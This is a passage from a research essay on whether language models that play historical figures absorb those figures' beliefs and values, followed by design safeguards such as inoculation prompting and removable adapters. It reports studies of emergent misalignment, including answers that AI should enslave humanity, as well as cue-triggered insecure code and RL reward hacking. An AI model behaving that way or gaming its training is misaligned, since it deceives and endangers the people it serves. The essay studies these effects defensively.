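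Newer models can change their stated moral views within a conversation too. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, had them debate the question with another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 24.9 per cent of the time. When they had to choose an action instead of stating a view, each changed its choice in about 40 per cent of cases. Each model argued one side and was also exposed to the other side's arguments, so we can't tell which caused the changes.

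The same researchers had models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Depending on the model, between 6.7 and 27.2 per cent of answers to political questions changed afterwards. The researchers had not assigned a persona or asked the models to agree with what they read. Retrieving a historical person's writings might therefore influence a model's later advice in the same conversation, even if the model never speaks as that person.

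### When training changes the weights

Starting a new conversation can't remove an influence that is in the weights. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The figure reached about 50 per cent in the most affected models.

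GPT-4o didn't play a character during this training, and the examples didn't discuss ethics. Under the persona selection model, flaws in the examples still suggest a bad character if nobody requested them, but not if someone did. Developers now use this difference in a technique called inoculation prompting. The account also fits the fact that most answers remained normal, since training had made a bad character more likely but not dominant.

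In another of their experiments, the training examples contained insecure code only after a particular cue, and the trained model was broadly misaligned only when that cue was present. A lasting change in the weights can therefore affect behavior in one context and not others. If an instruction to play the planter works as such a cue, fine-tuning could permanently teach the model his voice without affecting the farm owner's advice.

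Research from OpenAI further supports an explanation in terms of characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that largely controlled the effect and was otherwise strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters. They also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. A change that persists across conversations can therefore be fairly easy to reverse once someone notices it.

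Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), are one way to detect changes in a model's behavior outside the role. To build a vector for flattery, they have a model answer the same questions under instructions to flatter and under instructions not to, then subtract the second set's average activations from the first's. The method resembles the one behind the Assistant Axis, but it measures a particular trait and not just distance from the default. After fine-tuning, the researchers compared how far a model had moved along a vector with how strongly it showed the trait, and found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Their main traits were evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up, and the models were small. One could build a vector for the belief that some adults need a master and check whether training a model to speak as Aristotle moves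 its ordinary answers along that vector, though no one seems to have done so.

Reading the training data is a less reliable check. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that ordinary-looking data can have unexpected effects on a model, including giving it a nineteenth-century persona. Machine-learning researchers who looked at such data predicted the effect correctly in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A developer who reads a set of period dialogues and finds nothing alarming has therefore learned rather little about how training on them will affect the Assistant.

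### What separates a passing role from a lasting change

The clearest distinction is whether the influence comes from text in the model's context or from its weights. Even while the text is still in context, a role usually fades on its own, and ordinary requests speed this up. The slant of the material is more likely to persist, as it did with the Putin essays, even when the model has dropped the character's voice and identified the change of subject.

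In fine-tuning, the framing of the examples seems to matter more than how unpleasant they are. The model should learn little about the Assistant from speeches that follow a clear request to play a planter. Character training is riskier because it aims to make an outlook the default, and so tends to leave out the request. That may be harmless in a museum chatbot that never plays anyone else, but it is dangerous if the same model also answers the farm owner's questions. However, the evidence for this distinction comes mostly from fine-tuning on insecure code, and someone would have to repeat the experiment with speeches like the planter's before a developer could rely on it.

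Hardly any of these results involve period values. The author character in the Llama safety test wanted to subjugate women, but he belonged to no particular century. The best-known error of the model trained on archaic bird names was factual, and experiments with truth probes also deal mainly with facts. A model that answers as if the year were 1880 might well give an 1880 answer about a wife's duties, because it learned both from the same writers. Or it might combine the old date with the Assistant's ordinary morals.

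The closest evidence that a historical person's values can spread beyond a role comes from the team that discovered the bird-name effect. They fine-tuned a model on data that never named Adolf Hitler, and it took on his persona and gave harmful answers on many subjects. This shows that training can make a historical character the model's default persona. But Hitler is also the villain most familiar to the model, so the result may depend more on his being a villain than on his being a historical figure. The effect of a persona like a planter who believes he is a kind master, and argues like Fitzhugh, would be harder to predict and probably harder to detect.

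## Does a model that plays a historical person come to treat that person's beliefs as true?

A model fine-tuned to speak as Charles Darwin will tell a user that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that fills all of space. Physicists abandoned the aether in the early twentieth century, a fact that appears many times in the model's training texts. The model may only be playing a part, or the fine-tuning may have changed what it treats as true. In June 2026, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black published the most direct attempt so far to distinguish these possibilities, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They found that prompts and ordinary fine-tuning on a character's speech change what a model says far more than what it treats as true, while deeper character training begins to change both. Nearly all the beliefs they gave their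 historical characters concern facts, so the results bear on values only indirectly.

### Fifteen people and their mistakes

Ten of the study's 15 main personas are real people, including Herodotus, Machiavelli, Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. Historical people suit the question because researchers can establish what they would have got wrong and what a modern model knows, whereas nobody can say with much confidence which facts a fictional character such as Voldemort accepts.

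Claude Opus 4.6 wrote sets of 120 statements for each persona. The main comparison is between two sets of falsehoods on similar topics. Darwin would have believed one set, which includes the claim about the aether, and rejected the other, which includes the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. A model that merely became less careful about truth when playing Darwin should treat both sets as truer, while one that took on his outlook should do so only for the falsehoods he believed. Other sets contained truths he accepted, such as evolution by natural selection, and truths he would have rejected, such as continental drift.

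The researchers produced the personas in four ways. One was a prompt that described the person's period, manner and knowledge. Another gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming the person. A third, in-character fine-tuning, trained the model on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 300 everyday questions, written as each persona.

The deepest method was *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). A developer first writes a constitution that describes the character. The model then learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and finally from generated introspective writing. This last stage matters here because it trains the model on how the character sees itself as well as how it converses.

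### How to read a truth probe

A truth probe looks for a pattern inside the model that separates true statements from false ones. As the model reads a statement, each layer produces a list of numbers, h. The researchers feed it many plain statements whose truth they know and find weights w and a constant b that make the score

s = w · h + b

high for true statements and low for false ones. As *Still no lie detector for LLMs* explains, the probe receives only these internal numbers and never the sentence, so it can succeed only if the model's activity carries information about truth.

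Raw scores mean little on their own, so Sturgeon and colleagues put them on a scale where the average known falsehood is 0 and the average known truth is 1:

position = (s − F) / (T − F),

where F and T are the average scores of known false and true statements. Suppose F is −2 and T is 3. If training raises the score of the aether statement from −1.5 to −0.5, its position rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The lift is 0.2, and the model still treats the claim as much closer to false than to true.

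Fine-tuning can also change how a model encodes truth, which would make a probe trained on the original model unreliable. To check for this, the researchers trained new probes on the fine-tuned models and compared them with the original probe. The new probes pointed in nearly the same direction as the original after in-character fine-tuning, but differed considerably from it after Open Character Training.

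### Defending a claim and reasoning from it

Two behavioural tests check whether the model acts as though a claim were true. In the challenge test, the model states the claim and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model then judges whether the first defends the claim, withdraws it or hedges. In the reasoning test, the user later asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. For example, after hearing about the aether, a user might ask whether light could cross a region with no aether. Someone who believed in the aether should say no.

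When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned model playing Darwin withdrew its claim but stayed in character, saying that the question was "quite beyond my competence". The challenge test is useful because a model can drop a belief while still keeping up the voice perfectly.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the main model, and the available figures for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. The last row comes from models with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that follows training on narrow flawed data. Here the data was bad medical advice. Those models were tested on a different set of statements, such as Holocaust denial and praise for Stalin.

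| Training | Llama: probe lift | Llama: defended when challenged | Llama: used in later reasoning | Qwen: probe lift | Qwen: defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-character fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% | +0.05 | 17% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% | +0.09 | 42% |
| Emergent misalignment (different statements) | +0.28 | 56% | 82% | +0.13 to +0.16 | 43% |

Prompting had an even shallower effect than fine-tuning. When told to be Darwin or Curie, Llama claimed the identity every time, but it defended the person's false beliefs less often than the fine-tuned models did. A persona prompt lowered the probe scores of all kinds of statements, including true ones, but for all 15 personas it lowered the scores of the persona's own false beliefs least. For example, the model did not come to treat the existence of the aether as true, but the score for that claim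 fell less than the score for the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

### Why the researchers call role-play shallow

Sturgeon and colleagues think of belief as having layers: saying a sentence, defending it, reasoning from it, and representing it internally as true. Prompts and in-character fine-tuning easily get a model to say the sentence but hardly affect the other layers. Their explanation, which fits the persona selection model, is that the model already learned a representation of Darwin from its original training texts, and fine-tuning only selects it.

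The Darwin persona may also back down when experts disagree because its prompt describes him as modest and willing to "acknowledge uncertainty". But modesty can't fully explain the results across all 15 personas. The fine-tuned models defended truths that the person accepted 65 per cent of the time, false beliefs that the person held 14 per cent of the time, and falsehoods that the person would have rejected less than 1 per cent of the time. Although the personas make claims that fit their period, how firmly they defend a claim seems to depend on whether it is true by modern knowledge.

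Open Character Training is the intermediate case. It made Llama defend the persona's mistakes more than four times as often as in-character fine-tuning did. Compared with the original model, the trained models were also 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny truths known today that the persona would not have accepted, and the denial rate rose for every persona. A model trained this way to play Darwin is therefore more likely both to insist on the aether and to reject continental drift. Prompting and in-character fine-tuning produced no comparable change in how the probe scored these rejected truths.

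The amount of training doesn't explain why in-character fine-tuning is so shallow. A model trained to speak as Ada Lovelace received 7,049 examples, the same number as a misaligned model, with the same settings. It defended her false beliefs 3 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 26 per cent of the time, while the misaligned model defended its own statements 46 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 91 per cent of the time. The content of the examples matters more than their number, which is consistent with the idea that training on a constitution and introspective writing has a deeper effect than training on dialogue.

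### Is emergent misalignment really deeper?

The study's main ranking places role-play at the surface, character training deeper, and emergent misalignment deepest. The deep end of the ranking is less certain than it appears in the table.

The misaligned model's lift of 0.28 is the average for the two kinds of statement that moved most, historical denial and praise for people responsible for atrocities. Averaged over all 13 kinds that the researchers tested, the lift on Llama is about 0.11, almost the same as the 0.12 for character training. The figures for the misaligned model and for character training also come from different layers. At the layer used for the misaligned model, character training produced a gap of 0.20 between the falsehoods that the persona believed and the matched ones.

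The size of that gap also depends on the probe and scale used to measure it. It falls to about 0.04 with the original model's probe and scale, but rises to 0.39 with the original probe and a scale recalibrated on the trained model. The researchers argue that the recalibrated figure shows a real shift that the old scale misses, and they found that most of the effect remained after they removed the direction that separates the two kinds of statement. These results are reasonable evidence of a shift, but they don't measure its size precisely.

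The behavioural tests don't separate the two methods cleanly either. Character training led models to defend the claims more, while misalignment training led them to use the claims more in reasoning. Misaligned models also defended false claims about harmless subjects at high rates, which the researchers interpret as general rigidity. Rigidity alone can't explain the result, though, because these models defended their misaligned falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56 per cent against 35 on Llama). But the two methods were tested on different statements, so the comparison can't show that misalignment training has a deeper effect than character training. The contrast between in-character fine-tuning and Open Character Training is much better supported, because both were tested on the same kinds of historical claim.

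### What else could a probe be tracking?

A probe that separates true from false statements might be tracking how plausible they sound. For example, the existence of the aether sounds more plausible than the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, which contradicts common knowledge, though both are false. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Matching the topics makes it less likely, and measuring the change after training instead of the raw score makes it less likely still, but neither rules it out.

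They also tested whether the content of the prompt mattered. On Llama, replacing the biography with neutral facts from Wikipedia produced more than a third of the protective effect, and biographical facts about the wrong people produced about three quarters of it. Much of the effect on Llama therefore seems to come from a general push towards old ideas, not from Darwin in particular. On Qwen, only the correct biography worked.

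The measured strength of each method can also depend on which layer of the model researchers probe. An earlier release of the data for *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used a different layer of Qwen and showed much larger gaps for prompts than for fine-tuning. The later version showed larger gaps for fine-tuning. In both versions, the persona's own mistakes were relatively protected, so that result is more reliable than any ranking of methods by probe score.

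*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Working mainly with the same Llama model, the researchers found that a probe trained on one kind of truth usually works on others, including definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. But when the model had to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored only about 0.55, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Playing a liar is a more extreme role than playing Darwin, but an instruction to play a role can evidently disrupt the signal that is supposed to show what the model itself treats as true.

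Evidence from behaviour and probes is more persuasive together. The fine-tuned personas defended claims with a low probe score about 7 per cent of the time, and claims with a high score 27 per cent of the time. The correlation is weak, at 0.21, but it held for 14 of the 15 personas. The probe therefore picks up something that also affects behaviour, whether or not "belief" is the right word for it.

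### Representations that flip in conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a few exchanges could reverse how Google's Gemma 3 27B internally represents true and false statements. This seems to contradict the finding that role-play is shallow.

Their method used yes-or-no questions. For each question q, they gave the model both the correct answer a⁺ and the incorrect one a⁻, and added up the differences between the probe's scores φ:

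margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

The margin is positive when the model represents correct answers as truer than incorrect ones, and negative when it represents incorrect answers as truer. The probe's training included examples in which a user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the probe would not just track whatever answer the prompt called for.

The researchers then replayed a conversation in which the model speaks about the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. By the end, the margin for questions about those claims was negative, and the model's accuracy on those questions had fallen from 78 per cent to zero. On general science questions, accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 per cent and the margin stayed roughly the same. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had similar results. The effect was much the same when other models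 had written the conversations.

When Lampinen and colleagues had a model play both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the reading from its representations swung back and forth as it changed sides. A real change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every speech. The reading moved much less after a science-fiction story presented as a story. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing and don't show a change of belief.

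Much of the disagreement with Sturgeon and colleagues probably comes from the choice of statements. Lampinen and colleagues found the flips in claims that the model had just been discussing, and often appeared to have asserted. The Darwin prompt mentions natural selection, geology and taxonomy but not the aether. Most of the claims in the Darwin test are therefore closer to the general science questions, which stayed stable in the chakra conversation. If the model spent ten turns arguing for the aether as Darwin, the probe might flip for that claim and hardly move for others. No one seems to have run this version, which would help connect the two studies. The studies also used different models and probes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

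If the flips are only role-play, a probe shift after character training can't by itself prove belief either. Open Character Training may have taught Llama to stay in a role more thoroughly, including in the activity the probe measures. The shift is in the weights, so it is more durable than a shift in one conversation, but it may still be the same kind of change.

The Gemma study also found a direction for ethics, using questions with ethical and unethical answers, and it too reversed on opposite day. This is one of the few results here about something other than fact, but the user had explicitly asked for opposite answers, and the longer conversations tested only factual claims.

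### Do preferences shift more easily than facts?

The closest equivalent of the Darwin experiment for values measures which tasks a model prefers. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave models pairs of tasks and recorded which one they chose to complete. They used these choices to estimate how much a model favoured each of thousands of tasks, then trained a probe to predict these estimates from the model's internal activity.

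Gemma 3 27B read harmful and harmless answers on the same topics. As the Assistant, it scored the harmful ones 4.52 points lower. When a prompt made it play an evil character, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A control probe, trained on a separate model that only encodes text, still scored the harmful answers lower, so the wording of the conversation alone doesn't seem to explain the reversal. Pushing Gemma's activity along the preference direction could also shift its choices almost completely from one task to the other, whichever tested character it was playing.

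So a prompt that barely changes what a model treats as true may reverse what it treats as worth doing. That would make sense, because playing a character well requires its aims at every step but its mistaken physics only occasionally. However, the comparison involves two different models and two kinds of probe, and a character defined as evil differs greatly from a planter who thinks he is kind. Gilg and colleagues also measured preferences while the role was active. Their result shows that the same preference mechanism operates for whichever character is speaking, but it does not show that the Assistant keeps the evil character's preferences afterwards.

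Results from behavioural tests are more mixed. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues scored models separately on how firmly they adopted an identity and how far they drifted towards harmful answers. They used Stalin and Marie Curie as well as the fictional Voldemort and Darth Vader. Many models fully claimed the identity but drifted little, and none drifted much without adopting it. For example, four versions of GPT-4.1 all introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version that had learned the role from biographical examples refused, while the version directly instructed to play him recommended discrediting the journalists.

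In GPT-4.1, a two-sentence prompt produced an identity at least as firm as fine-tuning did. This doesn't contradict the Darwin results, because claiming to be somebody is the shallowest level of belief, but it is a reason not to assume that prompts never have deeper effects. The same Voldemort prompt had less effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.35 for depth, compared with 0.96 for Llama. Most of these scores rest on only eight samples per question. The drift score also consists almost entirely of tests for harm and misalignment, so the Curie persona scored near zero, and a persona that politely defended natural slavery might not score much higher.

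### The persona prompt is still there

Sturgeon and colleagues ran most of their tests with the persona prompt in place, including those of the models fine-tuned in character. This is the right way to test how deep a performance goes. But while a model is still instructed to play Darwin, its answers can't show whether it has adopted his beliefs.

Standard measures of belief can fail to distinguish pretending from believing. The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes attempts to make Llama 3.3 70B believe that honey spoils quickly. Fine-tuning on 10,000 invented documents had some success on four such measures, but a prompt that told the model to pretend the claim was true, and to answer accordingly, scored 100 per cent on all four. The challenge test is harder to pass by pretending, since the prompted personas mostly failed it, but a model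 trained to stay in character more consistently would presumably pass more often. That could explain some of the 62 per cent after Open Character Training.

A trained-in belief can disappear when the prompt no longer names the persona. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a false claim. The model then acted as though it believed the claim when a prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. If Open Character Training works similarly, much of the new worldview might appear only when a prompt names the character. Otherwise, the model would also express that worldview to users who never asked for Darwin.

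A further limitation is that Llama 3.3, from 2024, and Qwen 3, from 2025, are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla found that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted attempts to argue them into false beliefs in all five areas tested. Newer models consistently distinguished between accepting a premise for the sake of argument and coming to believe it. But Lampinen and colleagues saw larger shifts in the bigger Gemma models than in the smallest. A stronger model may be better both at taking on a role and at keeping it separate from its own beliefs, so we can't simply extrapolate from the Llama figures.

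### From the aether to natural slavery

The historical part of the study leaves out values largely by design. The instructions for writing the personas' false beliefs called for claims that are "objectively false" today and excluded subjective, unfalsifiable and still debatable ones. But they allowed social and philosophical assumptions that have since been overturned, so a few items may come close to values.

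Clearly evaluative statements appear in the appendices, but only in the tests of emergently misaligned models. Examples include claims that genocide can be justified and that torturing animals for entertainment is acceptable. On Llama, endorsements of violence had a lift of 0.03 and general moral statements 0.05, compared with 0.29 for historical denial. But praise for people responsible for atrocities, such as the claim that Hitler was a visionary leader, had a lift of 0.27, and such praise is largely a value judgement. The probe may be unreliable for general moral claims, or the training may have changed the model's verdicts on historical figures more than its moral principles. We can't tell which from these results, and the historical personas were not tested on these statements.

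A value version could keep the design and change the statements. For Aristotle, they might look like this:

| | Aristotle would endorse | Aristotle would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Most people now reject | Some people may justly be owned by others. | Every prisoner of war deserves to be a slave. |
| Most people now accept | Rulers should govern for the good of the ruled. | Nobody may own another person. |

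The two statements in the top row are a pair like the aether and the orbiting Sun. Both defend slavery, but Aristotle conceded that a captive may not deserve to be enslaved. A model that became more favourable to both statements would be coming to favour slavery in general rather than adopting Aristotle's view of it.

His doctrine also has a factual half, that some adults cannot deliberate for themselves, and an evaluative half, that others may therefore own them. Researchers could test the first with the existing truth probe. For the second, they would need a probe trained on moral judgements or preferences, and would have to check that it still worked while the model was playing a role. They would also need a different challenge, because a person with firm values may reasonably ignore "Many experts disagree", even though it is a good reason to hesitate about physics. A better challenge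 would be an argument, such as that a slave who manages his master's household is plainly deliberating.

For the reasoning test, the model would advise the farm owner about his seasonal workers, first as Aristotle and then in a new conversation with no persona prompt. Researchers would compare models given the role through prompting, in-character fine-tuning and Open Character Training. They would also train a model in the same way to speak as one of the ancient opponents of slavery whom Aristotle was answering. If both trained models sounded Greek without a persona prompt, but only the Aristotle model's advice was to keep the workers' passports, the training would have passed on Aristotle's values as well as his style of speech.

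## How can a system be built to voice past values without adopting them?

Companies that run chatbots can't wait for such experiments, because users already ask chatbots to speak as planters and philosophers. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models on written rules, some of which affect whether a model may give the planter's speech and how it should then advise the farm owner.

### What developers tell their models

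OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override its root rules in a conversation, but users can change many of its defaults, and context alone can override the weakest ones. In one example, a user's request for a realistic pirate is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing. A request for a realistic plantation owner would presumably relax the model's default politeness in the same way.

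OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based only on what it thinks they want to hear. Under this rule, the model may give a planter's view of slavery to a student who asks for it, but it shouldn't advise a farm owner as a planter would just because he complains about his workers.

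OpenAI also commits never to let its models facilitate forced labour or human trafficking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found these red lines unchanged. Keeping a worker's passport is a common means of forced labour, so the advice to the farm owner is forbidden whatever character the model is playing. A speech defending slavery in the 1850s doesn't cross this red line, because it doesn't help anyone hold a worker today.

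These rules are less clear about how long a role lasts. The 2025 version told models that if they couldn't tell a follow-up question from a change of subject, they should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applied. If that advice still holds, a student who has been questioning the planter and then asks how much her family should pay its cleaner could get the planter's answer. The rules also don't settle how persuasive a repugnant speaker may be. A courteous planter with good arguments is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

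Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true, while a performative assertion is one that both parties know isn't a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it says false things in a role that a user asked it to play. Businesses that build on Claude may give it a persona with another name and personality, but they may not instruct it to abandon its principles while playing the part, or to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. Anthropic compares Claude to a good actor, whose own values stay the same from one part to the next.

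Anthropic also allows something close to Raz's detached statements. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can ask what Claude thinks of tarot. In the same way, Claude could explain what a code of honour required of an officer.

Three problems remain open when an AI speaks as a historical figure. The definition of a performative assertion depends on what "both speakers" know, and a 12-year-old may not know which of Aristotle's sentences are invented. The definition also treats the planter's opinions and factual claims alike, although a student may copy down his claim that slaves ate better than mill workers. Finally, Anthropic leaves Claude to judge whether a speech is too harmful to give, weighing educational value against things like the listener's vulnerability. Two good judges could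 weigh these differently when a Black pupil asks the planter about herself.

Written rules also describe what a developer wants, which may differ from what its models do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admitted its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025) turned developers' published rules into test cases and had language models judge the answers of 16 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, following an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84 per cent of the time on average, while GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on OpenAI's rules. Both models are now old, and the averages cover many rules unrelated to role-play. But a designer shouldn't assume that a written rule will keep the planter's values out of the farm owner's advice.

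### A frame, a date and a source

The easiest measure is to state who is speaking, where and in what year. The year matters because Henry Ford should answer questions about antisemitism differently in 1921 than in 1927. An accurate description helps fidelity as well as honesty, since Underwood and colleagues found that models are worse at writing in a period voice when the description of the speaker is wrong.

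A planter who keeps remarking that people now reject his views no longer speaks like a planter, so the program should print that disclaimer outside his speech. It should repeat the disclaimer with every reply so that screenshots include it. Even then, the disclaimer protects readers better than it protects the model, since an explicit warning didn't stop the Putin essays from affecting GPT-4o's later ratings.

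A designer can go further and pair each depicted speech with an ascription. Suppose the planter says, "We feed a man when he is past work. Your mill-owner turns him into the road." A note below, in the Assistant's voice, could say that George Fitzhugh argued this in *Cannibals All!* (1857), and that Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved, described hunger and whippings. The student gets the argument at full strength, along with a claim that she or her teacher can look up.

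This works only if the note is accurate. Models sometimes invent references, and they soften views that conflict with their training, even in summaries. Having the program copy the passage from a stored text is safer than letting the model describe it. The note also interrupts the conversation, which matters more to a novelist than to a history class, so a writing tool might show it only when the user clicks a button.

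### The person's own words

A system can also draw its answers from what the person wrote. The strictest version only selects passages, as the recorded-testimony projects do. A looser version retrieves passages and has the model write an answer from them. The designer can then require every sentence to be based on a retrieved passage and, when the search finds nothing, have the planter say he has never considered the matter.

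The strict version is faithful to the words but often fails to answer the question, and a student might mistake the planter's silence for indifference. The looser version can answer such questions, but the model tends to soften or caricature the planter's views.

Retrieval can't cause a lasting change in a model, but the reading experiment by Geng and colleagues suggests that the passages alone can shift its political answers within a conversation. A program can limit this effect by inserting a few short passages for each question and deleting them before the next.

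### A way out of the role

The user should be able to end the role and find out what the Assistant thinks. A typed request is unreliable for this, because "Are you a real man, sir?" may be a sincere question or part of the role-play. A button outside the conversation avoids this ambiguity.

What happens after the user presses the button matters more. Fraile Navarro's experiment suggests that a model which loses its role instruction will usually identify itself correctly when asked. But a model can drop the voice and keep the slant, as the Putin essays showed, so the button should open a new conversation that contains none of the planter's speeches. The student can still see the old transcript, but the model can't. If she wants the Assistant to comment on something the planter said, she can paste in that passage, though this lets a little of his influence back in.

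This measure barely reduces fidelity, as long as only the user can trigger it. A model that leaves the role by itself whenever the subject becomes painful would give the student a planter who talks frankly about cotton but says nothing about whippings.

### A character that can be unplugged

Prompts may not be enough to keep a museum's AI in character as a plantation owner all afternoon. The museum could train a model for the role, but character training is plausibly the kind most likely to change a model's default behaviour. Anthropic warns in its constitution that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is.

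One answer is to keep the character in a separate model that never advises anyone. A cheaper one is a removable add-on. In low-rank adaptation, a common method of fine-tuning that Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer freezes the original weights and trains two small tables of numbers beside them. If W is one of the model's original tables, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted model uses

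W′ = W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000, or less than 1 per cent as many. When the developer removes B and A, what remains is exactly W, and the Assistant computes what it computed before anyone trained the planter.

This measure gives the firmest guarantee. It also allows the most faithful voice, because the developer can train the character as deeply as the museum likes and lift any limit on how far the model moves from the Assistant while the add-on is running. But the guarantee covers only the weights, so the program must also keep the planter's transcripts out of the Assistant's conversations, and the developer must keep them out of the training data for later models.

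The add-on doesn't restrain the planter himself. If a visitor asks him how to manage seasonal workers, he may well answer, and the visitor may act on it. The general rules may not help either, since Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A museum would need a second check, for instance a filter that detects requests for practical advice about present-day people and passes them to the Assistant. The filter should leave the planter's opinions alone, because removing hateful replies would misrepresent his views, as the contrite Himmler did.

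### Asking for the trait during training

Developers who want a single model, without an add-on to switch on and off, can use inoculation prompting to train it on unwanted behaviour while reducing that behaviour in its ordinary answers. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training example. The model then learns the trait as a response to that instruction and shows it less when the instruction is absent.

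Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* described the method in October 2025. In a simple test from the one subtitled *Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was attached to the examples, the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put little pressure on the model to use Spanish in general.

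The researchers also fine-tuned models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested with no instruction, or with one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, these models didn't show the broad misalignment that training on insecure code usually causes.

The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, includes a small test in which training favoured answers that were both playful and brief, with brevity as the unwanted trait. The researchers used half of 3,372 instructions for training and the other half for testing. When the training requests asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as under ordinary training but barely became briefer.

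They explain the results with a simple model, which amounts to

change without the instruction ≈ k × (trait level that training rewards − trait level the instruction already produces),

where k measures how far learning carries over from one context to the other. Take some invented figures. If training rewards a trait at a level of 80 and the instruction already produces 76, only 4 points are left to learn, and with k at 0.5 the model's ordinary answers move by 2. If the instruction produces 95, the result is −7.5, and training pushes the trait below where it started. The researchers saw a case of this, which they call overinoculation. They also report negative inoculation, which is what the formula would predict if an instruction made the trait rarer to begin with and so left more to learn.

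Both could happen with a planter. The instruction "You are a monstrous slaveholder" would probably produce a ranting villain, and training on calm speeches in Fitzhugh's manner would teach the model to tone him down. If the instruction makes a cautious model apologise for slavery, the model would have nearly everything to learn, and more of what it learned might spread. The formula therefore favours an instruction that describes the man accurately, such as one asking for a Virginian of 1857 who sincerely believes slavery is kinder than wage labour. Before training, the developer can check how closely the model's replies to this instruction match the examples.

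Anthropic has tried the method on a more realistic problem, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned in other ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports that adding one line presenting the cheating as acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated nearly every time. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of the work by Marks and colleagues, compares this with the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

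The method's main weakness is that the model keeps the trait. In the insecure-code experiment, the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, as did "You write secure code", which asks for the opposite. The models had evidently associated the behaviour with anything that resembled their training prompts. A model inoculated with "You are a planter who manages an estate" might therefore behave well in ordinary chats but return to the planter's values when an agricultural company tells it, "You advise people who manage estates", which is the setting in which the farm owner would use it.

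These experiments covered insecure code, cheating and style, but none trained a model on a historical person's values. The method suits that use rather well, because a request to play a planter is already an instruction to show the trait. The portrayal loses little fidelity while the instruction is present, but the voice should fade without it, so a museum that wanted a character who needs no prompting would be better off with an add-on.

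### A worked audit

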